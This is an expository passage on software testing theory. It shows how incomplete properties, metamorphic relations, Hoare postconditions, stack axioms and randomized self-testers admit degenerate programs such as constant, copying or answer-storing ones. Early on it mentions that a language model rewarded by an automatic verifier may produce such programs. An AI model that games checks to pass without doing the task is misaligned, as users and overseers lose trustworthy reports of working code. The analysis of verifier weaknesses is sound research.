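# Degenerate programs that satisfy incomplete properties and metamorphic relations

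## What a property check tests and what it leaves open

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaves correctly. The most familiar kind of test compares the output with a known right answer, such as checking that a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A property check instead uses a property, a statement that must hold of the program's behaviour for every valid input, such as "the output is in ascending order". A computer can check such a statement on millions of inputs without anyone working out the right answers by hand. However, wrong programs can satisfy it too, even trivial ones. For example, a sort that returns an empty list for every input passes because an empty list has no elements out of order. A program that passes in this way without doing the task is a degenerate program.

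How much this matters depends on who or what writes the code. A programmer trying to sort a list will seldom write a program that always returns an empty one. A search algorithm that keeps whatever passes the tests may well produce such a program, and so may a language model rewarded in training whenever an automatic checker, the verifier, accepts its output.

### The missing answer

A test oracle is any procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The problem hardly arises for some programs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of recent work, gives the example of a function that checks for leap years, where the right answers are common knowledge.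 For most real programs, nobody knows the answers beforehand, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Some programs were written to find the answer in the first place, and Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable.

Generating the inputs automatically makes the shortage worse. In property-based testing, a tool generates many random inputs and checks stated properties on each. Hughes, who co-created QuickCheck, the tool that began the practice, illustrates the difficulty in his tutorial *How to Specify It!* (2020) with a function that reverses a list. A hand-written test is easy because the tester knows that the reverse of 1, 2, 3 is 3, 2, 1. For a random list, the tester would need code that predicts the reversed list, which is another reverse function. Writing it takes as much work as writing the original, and a programmer who misunderstood the task the first time will probably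 misunderstand it the second.

Hughes avoids this by checking that reversing a list twice gives back the original, which requires no expected result. The correct function passes on 100 random lists. So does a function that returns its input unchanged, and it would pass on any list, because applying it twice also gives back the original. The hand-written test on 1, 2, 3 would catch it, because that test expects 3, 2, 1.

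### Postconditions, relations between runs, and reference solutions

Properties differ in how many of a program's inputs and outputs they relate. A postcondition relates one input to its output. For a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list, a suitable postcondition is that the result is a member of the list and no member exceeds it.

A metamorphic relation connects the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs are related. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) gives the usual example, sin(x) = sin(π − x). The tester picks any x, runs the program on x and π − x, and compares the two outputs without knowing what either should be. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, call x the source input and π − x the follow-up input. This is an invariance relation, because the output must stay the same when the input changes in a given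 way. Other metamorphic relations let the output change. For a program that computes eˣ, the results for a and −a must multiply to 1. Barr and colleagues also describe a relation for search engines, which amounts to requiring that a query for either of two terms return at least as many pages as a query for one of them.

Idempotence is the property f(f(x)) = f(x), meaning that applying f a second time changes nothing. Sorting is idempotent because sorting a sorted list leaves it unchanged. An idempotence check also compares two runs, using the first run's output as the second run's input.

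The most demanding check compares the program with a reference solution, a second program that the tester trusts. Barr and colleagues credit the independently written second version, or "pseudo-oracle", to Davis and Weyuker. The reference may be slow or crude. Hughes tests insertion into a binary search tree, which keeps its keys in order, against insertion into a sorted list. At first his check failed even though the tree code was correct, because the library function he used as the reference kept duplicate entries where the tree replaces them.

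*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) distinguishes full from partial postconditions. Both accept every correct output, but a full postcondition rejects every wrong output, while a partial one accepts some. If a tester checks only the first half of the postcondition for finding the largest number in a list, "the result is a member of the list", a program that returns the smallest number passes. If a tester checks only that a sort's output is as long as its input, a sort in descending order passes.

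Testing theorists describe the same defect in terms of the oracle. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) call an oracle sound for a test if a pass guarantees that the program behaved correctly on it. They observe that oracles are rarely sound in practice, for example because they check only some of the program's outputs. They also found that Gourlay's older framework required only that an oracle pass correct programs, a requirement that an oracle that passes everything meets.

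### Admitted functions

It helps to consider all the functions that pass at once. Let X be the set of valid inputs, Y the set of possible outputs and P a set of properties. The admitted functions of P are

A(P) = { f : X → Y such that f satisfies every property in P }.

The definition depends only on behaviour, so two programs that give the same output on every input count as one function. Adding a property q to P keeps only the members of A(P) that also satisfy q, so A(P ∪ {q}) is always contained in A(P). The intended function stays in the set as long as every property is true of it, but a single false property removes it. For example, Hughes at first required that the order of two insertions into a tree make no difference. His correct code failed, because when both insertions use the same key, the later value should replace the earlier one.

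Some properties hold for every function. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* proposes a metamorphic relation for the leap-year function that requires two runs on the same year to agree. Any function satisfies this, since a function by definition gives one output per input. The relation can expose a program whose answers vary from run to run, but not one that consistently gives wrong answers.

A set of properties pins down a function when every function that satisfies them is either the intended one or an alternative the user accepts. Suppose, for example, that the task is to convert text to British spelling and the only inputs are three words, numbered 1 for "grey", 2 for "gray" and 3 for "green". The correct program changes "gray" to "grey" and leaves the other two words alone. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions from the set {1, 2, 3} to itself. If we write each one as three digits, its outputs for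 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the intended function is 113.

| Requirement added | Functions still admitted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 27 |
| f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x | 123, 111, 222, 333, 113, 121, 122, 133, 223, 323 | 10 |
| f(1) = f(2) | 111, 222, 333, 113, 223 | 5 |
| f(3) = 3, and f(1) and f(2) both lie in {1, 2} | 113, 223 | 2 |
| f(1) = 1 | 113 | 1 |

Idempotence is a natural first requirement, because correcting corrected text should change nothing. Ten programs satisfy it. An idempotent function maps every input to a fixed value, meaning one that it leaves unchanged. If all three values are fixed, the function is the identity, 123. If only one is fixed, every input maps to it, which gives the three constant functions. If two are fixed, there are three ways to choose them and two places to send the remaining value, which gives six more. The ten include the program that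 does nothing and the one that replaces every word with "green".

The second requirement is an invariance relation, which says that the two spellings must lead to the same output. It rules out the identity function but leaves all the constant functions. The third requirement rules those out by demanding that "green" stay "green" and that neither spelling of "grey" turn into it. This is the first requirement that forces the program to keep different things apart. The two remaining functions differ only in which spelling they prefer, so the last line is needed only by a user who insists on British usage, not by one who merely wants consistent spelling.

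Requiring idempotence cut the 27 functions to 10, a larger reduction than any later step, but the requirement is redundant. Only functions 113 and 223 meet the second and third requirements, and both are idempotent. How many functions a property excludes depends on which other properties are already required, so a count for one property alone can mislead.

A property can reject almost every function and still accept trivial ones. Of the ten billion functions from a ten-element set to itself, only 2,237,921, or about one in 4,500, are idempotent. These include the identity and all ten constant functions. The count comes from sequence A000248 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists the number of idempotent functions on a set of each size.

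### Degenerate programs and other wrong ones

Degenerate programs commonly take one of three forms. A constant program gives the same output for every input. A copying program returns its input unchanged, such as a "reverse" function that returns the original list. A discarding program throws away data it should keep. In one of the faulty programs in Hughes's tutorial, for example, the insert operation drops the whole existing tree and returns a new one that holds only the new entry. The new tree is well-ordered, and a search for the new key succeeds. The forms overlap, since a sort that always returns the empty list is constant and also discards everything.

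For a leap-year function, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* suggests asserting that any year the program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. A program that returns "no" for every year passes this assertion because it never reports a leap year. It also passes the check that two runs agree.

A program that passes need not be trivial, though. One that reports every year divisible by 4 also meets the assertion, but it is wrong about 1900. Hughes points out that if the only check on tree operations is that they return properly ordered trees, every operation could return the empty tree, but the insert operation could also delete the key, and the operation that merges two trees could compute their difference. The last two take effort to write. When he planted eight faults in the tree code, from subtle to blatant, the checks on ordering missed five. The postconditions together found all eight, as did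 the metamorphic properties and the comparisons with the reference solution.

### Too few properties, or too few inputs

So far every property has held or failed on all inputs. A real test run covers a finite sample T, and more functions pass on the sample than satisfy the properties everywhere. Write A(P, T) for the functions that pass on T. If the properties are true of the intended function f*, then

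{f*} ⊆ A(P) ⊆ A(P, T).

Wrong programs can enter at each inclusion. A(P) contains more than the intended function when the properties are incomplete, and A(P, T) contains more than A(P) when the sampling is incomplete.

The three words show both. Ten functions pass an idempotence check on all three inputs, and more testing cannot lower that number because no inputs are left to try. Checking only input 1 lets 15 through, including 132, which swaps "gray" and "green" and would fail on either of the other inputs. Even if the specification is full agreement with a reference solution that computes 113, checking it only on inputs 1 and 2 lets 111, 112 and 113 pass. Since 111 is a constant, incomplete sampling here allows a degenerate program that the properties themselves exclude.

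Hughes's postcondition for insertion into a tree uses two keys. After the program inserts one, a search for that key must find the new value, and a search for any other key must give the same result as before. If a tester always picks the same key for both, the test never checks the second condition, and an insert operation that discards the old tree passes every time.

How the tool draws its inputs matters as much as how many it draws. Hughes illustrates this with the false property that two integers x and y are never equal. If the tool picked both uniformly from all 64-bit integers, it would in practice never find a counterexample. QuickCheck's standard generator, which favours small numbers, produces equal pairs in about 3.3% of cases, and a generator Hughes designed to produce them more often does so in 9.3%.

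Even logically equivalent properties can differ in how many tests they need to expose a fault. For one fault in the merge operation, a postcondition needed 50 random tests on average before it failed, while comparison with the reference solution needed 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, while the comparison checks all of the tree's contents, so the postcondition can run the faulty code many times without looking up a key that the fault affected.

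More or better inputs reduce the sampling gap, but the property gap closes only when someone thinks of another property. Fu and colleagues regard it as impossible to collect all the necessary properties of a program, so they propose a relative standard for metamorphic testing: every source input should take part in at least k relations whose requirements on the outputs differ in form. In their experiments on seven programs, test suites that scored higher on the resulting measure usually found more faults. Without the requirement that the forms differ, a tester could reach any k with invariance relations alone, all of which a constant function satisfies. Even with that requirement, a constant function can still pass, because it satisfies both "the two outputs are equal" and "the second output is at least as large as the first", which differ in form.

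## 1969 to 1978: axioms meant to determine a program, and the assumption of a competent programmer

The property gap would close if someone could write down everything that matters about a program. Between 1969 and 1978 computer scientists tried to do this, first for single programs and then for whole data types. They wanted to prove programs correct rather than test them. A proof covers every valid input, so it leaves no sampling gap. If a wrong program can still be proved to satisfy the stated properties, the fault is in the properties.

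### Preconditions and postconditions

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation P {Q} R. It means that if the statement P, the precondition, is true before program Q runs, then the statement R is true when Q finishes. His main example divides a non-negative integer x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Dividing 17 by 5 takes three subtractions and leaves q = 3 and r = 2. The postcondition is

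r < y and x = r + y × q.

The equation holds before the first subtraction because x = x + y × 0. Each subtraction preserves it, since taking y from r and adding 1 to q leaves r + y × q unchanged. The loop stops only when r < y, which completes the proof.

Hoare called this condition "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correctness, and degenerate programs can satisfy it. One such program overwrites the numbers it was supposed to divide, setting x to 0 and y to 1, and sets both q and r to 0. Then r < y because 0 < 1, and x = r + y × q because 0 = 0 + 1 × 0.

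A program can also pass by never finishing. P {Q} R requires R to hold only if Q finishes, so an endless loop satisfies every postcondition. This can be proved with Hoare's rules, because his rule for loops allows the conclusion that the loop's condition is false on exit. If the condition is always true, this conclusion is a contradiction, from which any R follows. When y = 0, his division program satisfies its postcondition only because it subtracts 0 forever. The postcondition requires a remainder less than y, and no remainder is less than 0. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes.

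The division specification can be fixed by adding three conditions: the precondition includes y > 0, the program must finish, and x and y must keep their original values. Only one answer then satisfies it. Any two valid remainders differ by a multiple of y, and both lie between 0 and y − 1, so they must be equal. The remainder then determines the quotient.

Hoare left other gaps on purpose. He based integer arithmetic on nine axioms, such as x + y = y + x and x + 0 = x. They hold for the infinite set of non-negative integers and for the finite range that a computer can store, whether a sum that is too large halts the program, stays at the maximum or wraps round to 0. A programmer who relies on one of these treatments adds an axiom for it, such as max + 1 = 0 for wrapping round. In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare explained that he wanted axioms strong enough for writing correct and efficient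 programs, yet weak enough to permit different implementations on the varied hardware of the time. He intended the axioms to admit several programs, provided that users could accept all of them.

### The stack and sufficient completeness

A data type is a kind of value together with the operations on it. One of the simplest is the stack, a pile of items that a program can add to or remove from only at the top. In *The Design of Data Type Specifications*, Guttag, Horowitz and Musser (1976) defined such types by equations between operations, which they called algebraic axioms. They wanted a specification to give just enough information to define the type, without limiting the choice of implementation.

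Their stack has five operations. In slightly simplified names, *new* creates an empty stack, *push* adds an item, *pop* removes the top item and returns the remaining stack, *top* returns the top item, and *isEmpty* tells whether the stack is empty. Every stack is either new or of the form push(s, i), where s is a smaller stack and i is the item added last. Guttag and colleagues call operations that can build every value of the type constructors. Six axioms give the result of each remaining operation on each of the two forms:

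| Operation | Applied to new | Applied to push(s, i) |
|---|---|---|
| isEmpty | true | false |
| pop | new | s |
| top | undefined | i |

These axioms are enough to answer any question about a stack. For example, if a program pushes 3 and then 7 onto a new stack and pops once, the top item is top(pop(push(push(new, 3), 7))). The axiom for pop reduces this to top(push(new, 3)), and the axiom for top reduces that to 3.

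John Guttag called a set of axioms for a type sufficiently complete if they reduce every expression that is built from the type's operations, and whose result belongs to another type, to a value of that other type. For a stack, the result is an item or a truth value, with no stack operation left in it. An expression whose result is itself a stack needs no such value, because a user learns about a stack only through top and isEmpty.

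As in the table, every operation that is not a constructor must have an axiom for every form a value can take. Some forms must be split into smaller cases. In their specification of a circular list, Guttag and colleagues give the operation that rotates the list three axioms, for lists with no items, one item, and two or more. Each axiom must also lead to an answer. The equation pop(push(s, i)) = pop(push(s, i)) fills its cell in the table but does not determine the result of pop. For a queue, where the oldest item comes out first, the axiom for finding the front item refers to the same operation on a queue with one item fewer, so the reduction ends. UNC-CH's course *COMP 410* presents Guttag's method as a systematic procedure for getting all the important behaviour into the axioms.

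Sufficient completeness guarantees enough axioms, but there can also be too many. Suppose we add an axiom that the order of two pushes doesn't matter, so that push(push(s, 3), 7) = push(push(s, 7), 3). Applying top to both sides gives 7 = 3. Bernot, Bidoit and Choppy (1986) therefore use both sufficient completeness and hierarchical consistency as criteria for a correct implementation. Hierarchical consistency requires that the new axioms never make different values of the existing types equal.

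Guttag and colleagues pose a puzzle about an operation on queues named MYSTERY. Applied to an empty queue, it returns an empty queue. Applied to a queue q followed by one more item i, it returns i followed by MYSTERY(q). The operation reverses the queue, and no other function satisfies both axioms, whereas other functions could pass Hughes's check of reversing twice. But the two axioms are themselves a recursive program, so whoever writes them has written the second reverse function that Hughes wanted to avoid. Guttag and colleagues would reply that the specification can be much shorter than the real program because it need not be efficient. Their definition of polynomials, with eleven operations, fits on a single page, and they estimate that conventional code might be several times as long.

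### Leaving out one axiom at a time

Each of the six axioms for the stack excludes programs that the other five admit:

| Axiom left out | A program that satisfies the other five |
|---|---|
| isEmpty(new) = true | isEmpty always returns false |
| isEmpty(push(s, i)) = false | isEmpty always returns true |
| pop(new) = new | popping an empty stack puts a 0 on it |
| pop(push(s, i)) = s | a cell that holds only the last item |
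| top(new) = undefined | the top of an empty stack is 0 |
| top(push(s, i)) = i | a depth counter |

The depth counter stores a single number. A new stack is 0, push adds 1 and ignores the item, and pop subtracts 1 unless the number is already 0. The stack is empty when the number is 0. Pushing and then popping restores the number, so the axioms for pop hold, and so do those for isEmpty. No remaining axiom specifies the top of a non-empty stack, so top can return 0 for every such stack. The program therefore meets five of the six axioms without storing any items.

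The single cell fails differently. Each push overwrites the previous item, and pop leaves a full cell unchanged. Immediately after a push, the top item and isEmpty are both correct. The fault appears only after a pop. If a program pushes 3, pushes 7 and pops, the top item should be 3, but the cell still holds 7.

The six axioms together determine every result of top and isEmpty, but not how the stack is stored. One common implementation keeps the items in an array, along with a count of the slots in use. Popping lowers the count but leaves the old item in its slot. Pushing an item and then popping it therefore changes the memory, which seems to violate pop(push(s, i)) = s. The equation holds if "=" between two stacks means that no sequence of operations can distinguish them. Users have no reason to care about the leftover item, so they accept this alternative.

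### The model with one element

No set of equations can exclude the program in which every type has only one value. It has one stack, one item and one truth value, with true and false as two names for the same thing. Both sides of any equation must equal the single value of their type, so every equation holds, including all six stack axioms.

Hoare's nine axioms for the integers also all hold if 0 is the only number and 1 is another name for it. Hoare offered max + 1 = 0 (wrapping round) and max + 1 = max (staying at the maximum) as alternative axioms, but both are true in this arithmetic because its largest number is also 0.

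Requiring some visible values to differ excludes these degenerate programs. Once true ≠ false, the axioms for isEmpty force new and push(s, i) to be different stacks. Stacks of different depths must then differ too, because popping both until one is empty leaves the other non-empty. If there is only one item, however, these requirements leave only a depth counter, which is a correct stack when all items are alike. To exclude it, the specification must also require some items to differ, such as 3 ≠ 7. Then push(s, 3) and push(s, 7) must be different stacks because their top items differ, so the program must store the items themselves.

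If the specification includes an equality test for items, requiring true ≠ false is enough to keep different items distinct. For example, if the axioms for the test give eq(3, 3) = true and eq(3, 7) = false, 3 and 7 cannot be the same item, because that would make true equal false.

Real programming languages already distinguish true from false, so programmers will not encounter the one-element model in its pure form. Something close to it is still possible whenever a check only compares a program's outputs with one another. This is how constant functions later came to satisfy metamorphic relations.

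### The competent programmer

Hoare expected program proving to be hard "even for programmers of high caliber". He wrote that programmers instead tried a program on particular cases, changed it when the results were wrong, and trusted it once it had worked on a reasonable variety of them. He said this often took more than half of a project's time.

Such tests cannot determine a function with infinitely many inputs if the program under test could be any program. One can always write a program that passes them all by storing the tested inputs with their correct outputs and returning 0 for every other input.

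The competent programmer hypothesis, which goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in 1978, avoids this by limiting the programs under consideration. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues formalize it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Given an intended function f, they ask for a finite set D of test inputs such that any program that is not pathological and agrees with f on all of D computes f. "Not pathological" means that a competent programmer who understands the task well wrote the program, so that if it is wrong, it is close to being right. If N is the set of functions computed by programs close to a correct one, the tests only have to rule out the functions in N other than f, instead of every function other than f.

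This makes it possible to measure how thorough a set of tests is. The tester makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on these mutants. A mutant is "killed" if its output differs from the original's on some test. A mutant that survives every test either computes the same function as the original or shows that a test is missing. Budd's Yale dissertation, *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data* (1980), credits his adviser, Richard Lipton, with originating the idea.

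A program can find the larger of two numbers by returning a if a > b and b otherwise. Four mutants of this program replace > with <, replace > with ≥, always return b, and always return a, respectively. The test (2, 1), which should return 2, kills the mutant with < and the one that always returns b. Adding the test (1, 2) kills the one that always returns a. The mutant with ≥ computes the same function as the original, so the two tests kill every mutant that can be killed. Yet a program that returns 2 for every input also passes both tests.

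A larger set of mutants would expose this. If one mutant returns 2 instead of a in the first case, the tester needs a test such as (3, 1) to kill it, and that test also catches the program that always returns 2. This is a small example of the coupling effect, described by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, which holds that tests that uncover simple errors in many cases also uncover much more complex ones. The coupling effect is separate from the competent programmer hypothesis because it concerns how errors combine, not who made them.

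The hypothesis is reasonable when a person writes the code. Programmers choose an algorithm that could work, and their mistakes tend to be ones such as a wrong comparison or a forgotten special case. They also revise the program when it misbehaves, as Hoare described, which brings it closer to correct before formal testing starts. Testers also have to restrict which programs they consider, because otherwise a program that stores the expected answers can pass any finite set of tests without being correct.

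Closeness here refers to the program's text, though, and a small change in the text can have a large effect. Replacing one comparison in a sorting program can make it sort in descending order. Deleting the line that stores the item in an array-based push leaves an operation that only updates the depth counter. So even a competent programmer can produce a degenerate program by accident, and a tester who checks stated properties instead of known answers still needs the axiom for top to detect the missing line. Researchers later used mutants that survived a set of properties to find out which properties the set lacked.

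As Budd and colleagues state it, the hypothesis assumes that the programmer is competent and understands the task. These assumptions alone do not imply that the program is close to correct, because the programmer must also be trying to carry out the task. Someone who understood sorting perfectly but wanted only to pass the tests could write the program with the stored answers, and would need a fair amount of skill to do it well.

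## 1989 to 1996: testing numerical programs by the equations they must satisfy

The competent programmer hypothesis makes testing manageable by assuming that the program is nearly right. From 1989, a few theoretical computer scientists showed that many numerical programs can be tested without this assumption. Their tests draw inputs at random and rely on theorems about the equations that a function satisfies, so they work regardless of who wrote the program or why.

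### Checkers and self-testers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced the program checker in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A checker for a function f takes a program P and a single input x, and decides whether P(x) is right. It may run P on other inputs. As Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) define it in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, the checker must answer "pass" with probability at least 2/3 if P is correct on every input, and "fail" with probability at least 2/3 if P(x) is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, either answer is acceptable. The probabilities come from the checker's own random choices, so they hold for every faulty program and every x. Running the checker many times and taking the majority answer makes an error as unlikely as the user wishes.

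Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld added the self-tester in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990). A self-tester judges the whole program. It must pass a program that is always right and fail one that is wrong on more than a chosen fraction of the inputs. To catch every faulty program, it would have to try every input. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006), in *Lecture 2*, give the example of a program that returns x for every x except 3, where it returns 2, so only a run on 3 can reveal the fault.

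Either definition would be easy to meet if the tester could contain a correct program for f. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld exclude this by requiring the tester to run faster than any correct program for f, not counting the time that P takes. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, a summary of their work, that such a tester must do something other than compute f. For multiplication, Devadas and Rubinfeld's tester spends time proportional to the number of digits, which is faster than any known method of multiplying.

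### Two laws that leave one function

For many numerical functions, testers can check metamorphic relations written as equations. Suppose P should compute the identity modulo R. It should return each number from 0 to R − 1 unchanged, and all sums wrap round at R. This trivial function stands in for a nontrivial one, the remainder of a long number on division by R, which is Warmbrand's simplest example and obeys the same two laws.

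The linearity law is P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). Let R = 10. Every number is a sum of ones, so P(x) must equal x × P(1). The law is therefore satisfied by exactly ten functions, x → cx for c from 0 to 9. The intended function has c = 1, and the constant function 0 has c = 0.

The neighbour law is P(x + 1) = P(x) + 1. It determines P once P(0) is known, so it also has ten solutions, x → x + b for b from 0 to 9. None is constant, since no number equals itself plus 1.

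A function that obeys both laws must have cx = x + b for every x. Setting x = 0 gives b = 0, and setting x = 1 then gives c = 1. Of the ten billion functions from ten numbers to ten numbers, ten satisfy each law and only the identity satisfies both.

### Laws that nearly hold

When R is large, a tester cannot check a law on every input, so they check it on random ones. A program that breaks the law on a tiny fraction of inputs will usually pass, so the tester needs to know how wrong such a program can be.

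Let R be a large number divisible by 4. Consider a program that returns x when x is in the lower half of the range and x + R/4 when x is in the upper half. The program is wrong on half of all inputs, but it breaks the neighbour law at only two, R/2 − 1 and R − 1, where it crosses from one half to the other. Everywhere else, neighbouring inputs have the same error, so the error cancels. If R is a million, a thousand random checks of the neighbour law have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding a violation.

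The linearity law, by contrast, fails for this program on about five pairs in eight. P(x) + P(y) includes the extra R/4 once for each of x and y that lies in the upper half, and P(x + y) includes it once if the sum lies there. The two sides match about half the time when at most one of x and y is in the upper half, and never when both are.

| Program, for large R | Inputs with a wrong answer | Pairs that break the linearity law | Inputs that break the neighbour law |
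|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | all but one | none | all |
| 2x | all but one | none | all |
| x + 1 | all | all | none |
| x, except for an error at one input | 1 | about 3 in R | 2 |
| x on the lower half, x + R/4 on the upper half | half | about 5 in 8 | 2 |

The last two programs break the neighbour law equally often, although one is wrong on a single input and the other on half of them. A low failure rate for the neighbour law is therefore little evidence of how many answers are wrong. The failure rate for the linearity law does track the distance from a linear function, which makes that law useful on random inputs.

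Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan made the distinction precise in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). A law characterizes a family of functions if exactly the members of that family satisfy it. The characterization is robust if every function that satisfies the law on most inputs agrees with some member of the family on most inputs. Both laws characterize a family of R functions, but only the linearity law does so robustly.

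### Why a program that nearly passes is nearly linear

The linearity test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and rejects if P(x) + P(y) differs from P(x + y). Let ρ be the probability that one round rejects. Let δ be the distance from P to the nearest linear function, meaning the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves that

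ρ ≥ min(δ/2, 1/6).

If a round rejects with probability ρ below 1/6, then P agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction 2ρ of its inputs.

The proof builds that linear function, g, out of P itself. For a given x, g(x) is the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y. If P were exactly linear, this difference would equal P(x) for every y. The rest of the proof uses three facts about g.

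1. *g is close to P.* If g(x) differs from P(x), at least half the votes on x must differ from P(x), because otherwise P(x) would have won. Each vote that differs is a pair on which the test rejects. So if g and P disagree on a fraction B of the inputs, the test rejects at least B/2 of all pairs, and B is at most 2ρ.

2. *Every vote is lopsided, even on inputs where P is wrong.* Take two random voters y and z, and let d = z − y. Their votes on x agree whenever P(y) + P(d) = P(z) and P(x + y) + P(d) = P(x + z), since both steps from y to z then add the same amount, P(d). Each of these equations is the linearity law on a random pair, so each fails with probability ρ. Two random voters therefore agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ. That can happen only if a single answer has at least that share of the votes, which is more than two thirds.

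3. *g is exactly linear.* Fix any x and y and pick a random r. By the previous step, each of the equations g(x) = P(x + r) − P(r), g(y) = P(r) − P(r − y) and g(x + y) = P(x + r) − P(r − y) fails with probability at most 2ρ, which is less than 1/3. Some r must then satisfy all three. Adding the first two gives g(x) + g(y) = P(x + r) − P(r − y), which is g(x + y).

The limit of 1/6 comes from this last step, where three failure probabilities of 2ρ must add up to less than 1. Rubinfeld and Shin (2006), in *Lecture 3*, credit Don Coppersmith with a higher limit: any rejection rate below 2/9 implies a distance of at most half that rate. Coppersmith also found that this guarantee fails at 2/9. MIT OpenCourseWare has a version of his example for arithmetic modulo 9, in which the program rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 3. The test rejects it only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or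 both leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens for 18 of the 81 pairs. No linear function agrees with the program on more than a third of the inputs. The worst-case distance can therefore jump from about 1/9 to 2/3 as the rejection rate reaches 2/9.

Neither bound depends on R. If a program disagrees with every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, each round rejects it with probability at least 5%, so 90 rounds, which take 270 runs of the program, miss it less than 1% of the time. Storing the right answers to a list of test inputs doesn't help a program pass, because the tester draws new inputs after the program is finished.

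*On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) calls this test perhaps the earliest property tester, meaning a test for whether a function belongs to a family or is far from every member. Goldreich lists finding the exact rejection rate guaranteed at each distance as an open problem. The test also became a component of probabilistically checkable proofs, which a computer can verify by reading a few randomly chosen places. The supplier of such a proof may well want to deceive, so the test could not rely on an assumption of competence and good faith.

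### The two tests together

The linearity test shows that P is close to some function x → cx, but it does not determine c. The constant 0, for example, passes every round. The neighbour test, though weak on its own, can then check whether c is 1. If P agrees with cx on all but a fraction δ of the inputs, then P(x + 1) − P(x) equals c on all but a fraction 2δ of them. When c is not 1, the neighbour law therefore fails on nearly every input, and a few random checks will detect the failure.

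Checking one known answer, P(1) = 1, cannot replace the neighbour test. It forces c = 1 for exactly linear functions but not for nearly linear ones. A program that returns 1 for the input 1 and 0 for everything else gives the known answer and breaks the linearity law on only about 3 in every R pairs. Checking the neighbour law at random inputs catches this program at once.

For the remainder function, the tester in Warmbrand's guide runs 864 ln(4/β) rounds of the linearity test and 32 ln(4/β) rounds of the neighbour test, where β is the chance of a wrong verdict that the user will tolerate. It fails the program if more than 1 in 72 linearity rounds or more than 1 in 4 neighbour rounds go wrong. At β = 1%, that is about 5,200 linearity rounds and 192 neighbour rounds. With probability at least 99%, the tester then passes any program that is wrong on at most 1 input in 432, and fails any program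 that is wrong on at least 1 in 8. Between those error rates, it may do either. The neighbour test can be shorter and more tolerant because it only has to distinguish c = 1 from the other values of c.

Integer multiplication needs no neighbour test. Suppose a program P is meant to multiply numbers below 2ⁿ by a fixed number b. Devadas and Rubinfeld check that P(x₁) + P(x₂) equals P(x), where x is the sum of x₁ and x₂, wrapped round at 2ⁿ. If the sum wrapped round, they add b × 2ⁿ to P(x). A computer can find b × 2ⁿ with almost no work by writing n zeros after b in binary. If n = 8 and b = 3, for example, 200 and 100 add up to 300, which wraps round to 44, and the correct outputs satisfy 600 + 300 = 132 + 768. A program that always returns 0 fails this check because 0 does not equal 768. The value of b × 2ⁿ does not come from P, so the check also rules out programs that multiply by any number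 other than b.

### Self-correction

The vote in the proof can also be run as a program. Suppose P has passed the tests and agrees with the intended linear function on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. To find the right answer for x, the program repeatedly picks a random y and computes P(y) + P(x − y), then returns the most common result. Although y and x − y depend on each other, each is uniformly random, so P is wrong on each with probability ε. Each vote is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even when P(x) is wrong. Rubinfeld and Chronis assume that ε is at most 1/8, which makes this probability at least 3/4.

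Their program with the single fault P(3) = 2 shows this modulo 10. Of the ten possible values of y, only 0 and 3 use the faulty output and give a vote of 2. The other eight give the correct answer, 3. For instance, y = 5 gives P(5) + P(8) = 13, which is 3 modulo 10.

Self-correction depends on the tests that come before it. It makes the program with the shifted upper half worse. That program correctly returns 0 for the input 0, but R − 2 of the R possible votes are for R/4, because exactly one of y and −y lies in the upper half for all but two values of y. Self-correction also turns a program close to constant 0 into exactly constant 0, because the vote restores the nearest linear function.

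A tester and a corrector can be combined into a checker, which runs the tester on P, then computes the corrected answer for x and compares it with P(x). A correct program passes both stages. If P(x) is wrong, either P has too many errors and the tester rejects it, or it has few and the corrected answer will almost certainly differ from P(x).

The method extends to any function whose value at x can be computed easily from its values at a few inputs, each uniformly random. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld call this random self-reducibility. For multiplication modulo R, the method splits each factor into two random parts and adds up the four partial products. Modulo 10, with 7 = 4 + 3 and 8 = 9 + 9, the product 7 × 8 becomes 36 + 36 + 27 + 27 = 126, which reduces to 6, as 56 does. Warmbrand's version allows the program to be wrong on up to 1 input in 16, so all four products are right at least three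 quarters of the time.

### Polynomials and other functional equations

Linear functions are polynomials of degree 1 without a constant term, and Rubinfeld and Sudan extended the approach to polynomials of higher degree. For degree 2 the law is

P(x) − 3P(x + h) + 3P(x + 2h) − P(x + 3h) = 0.

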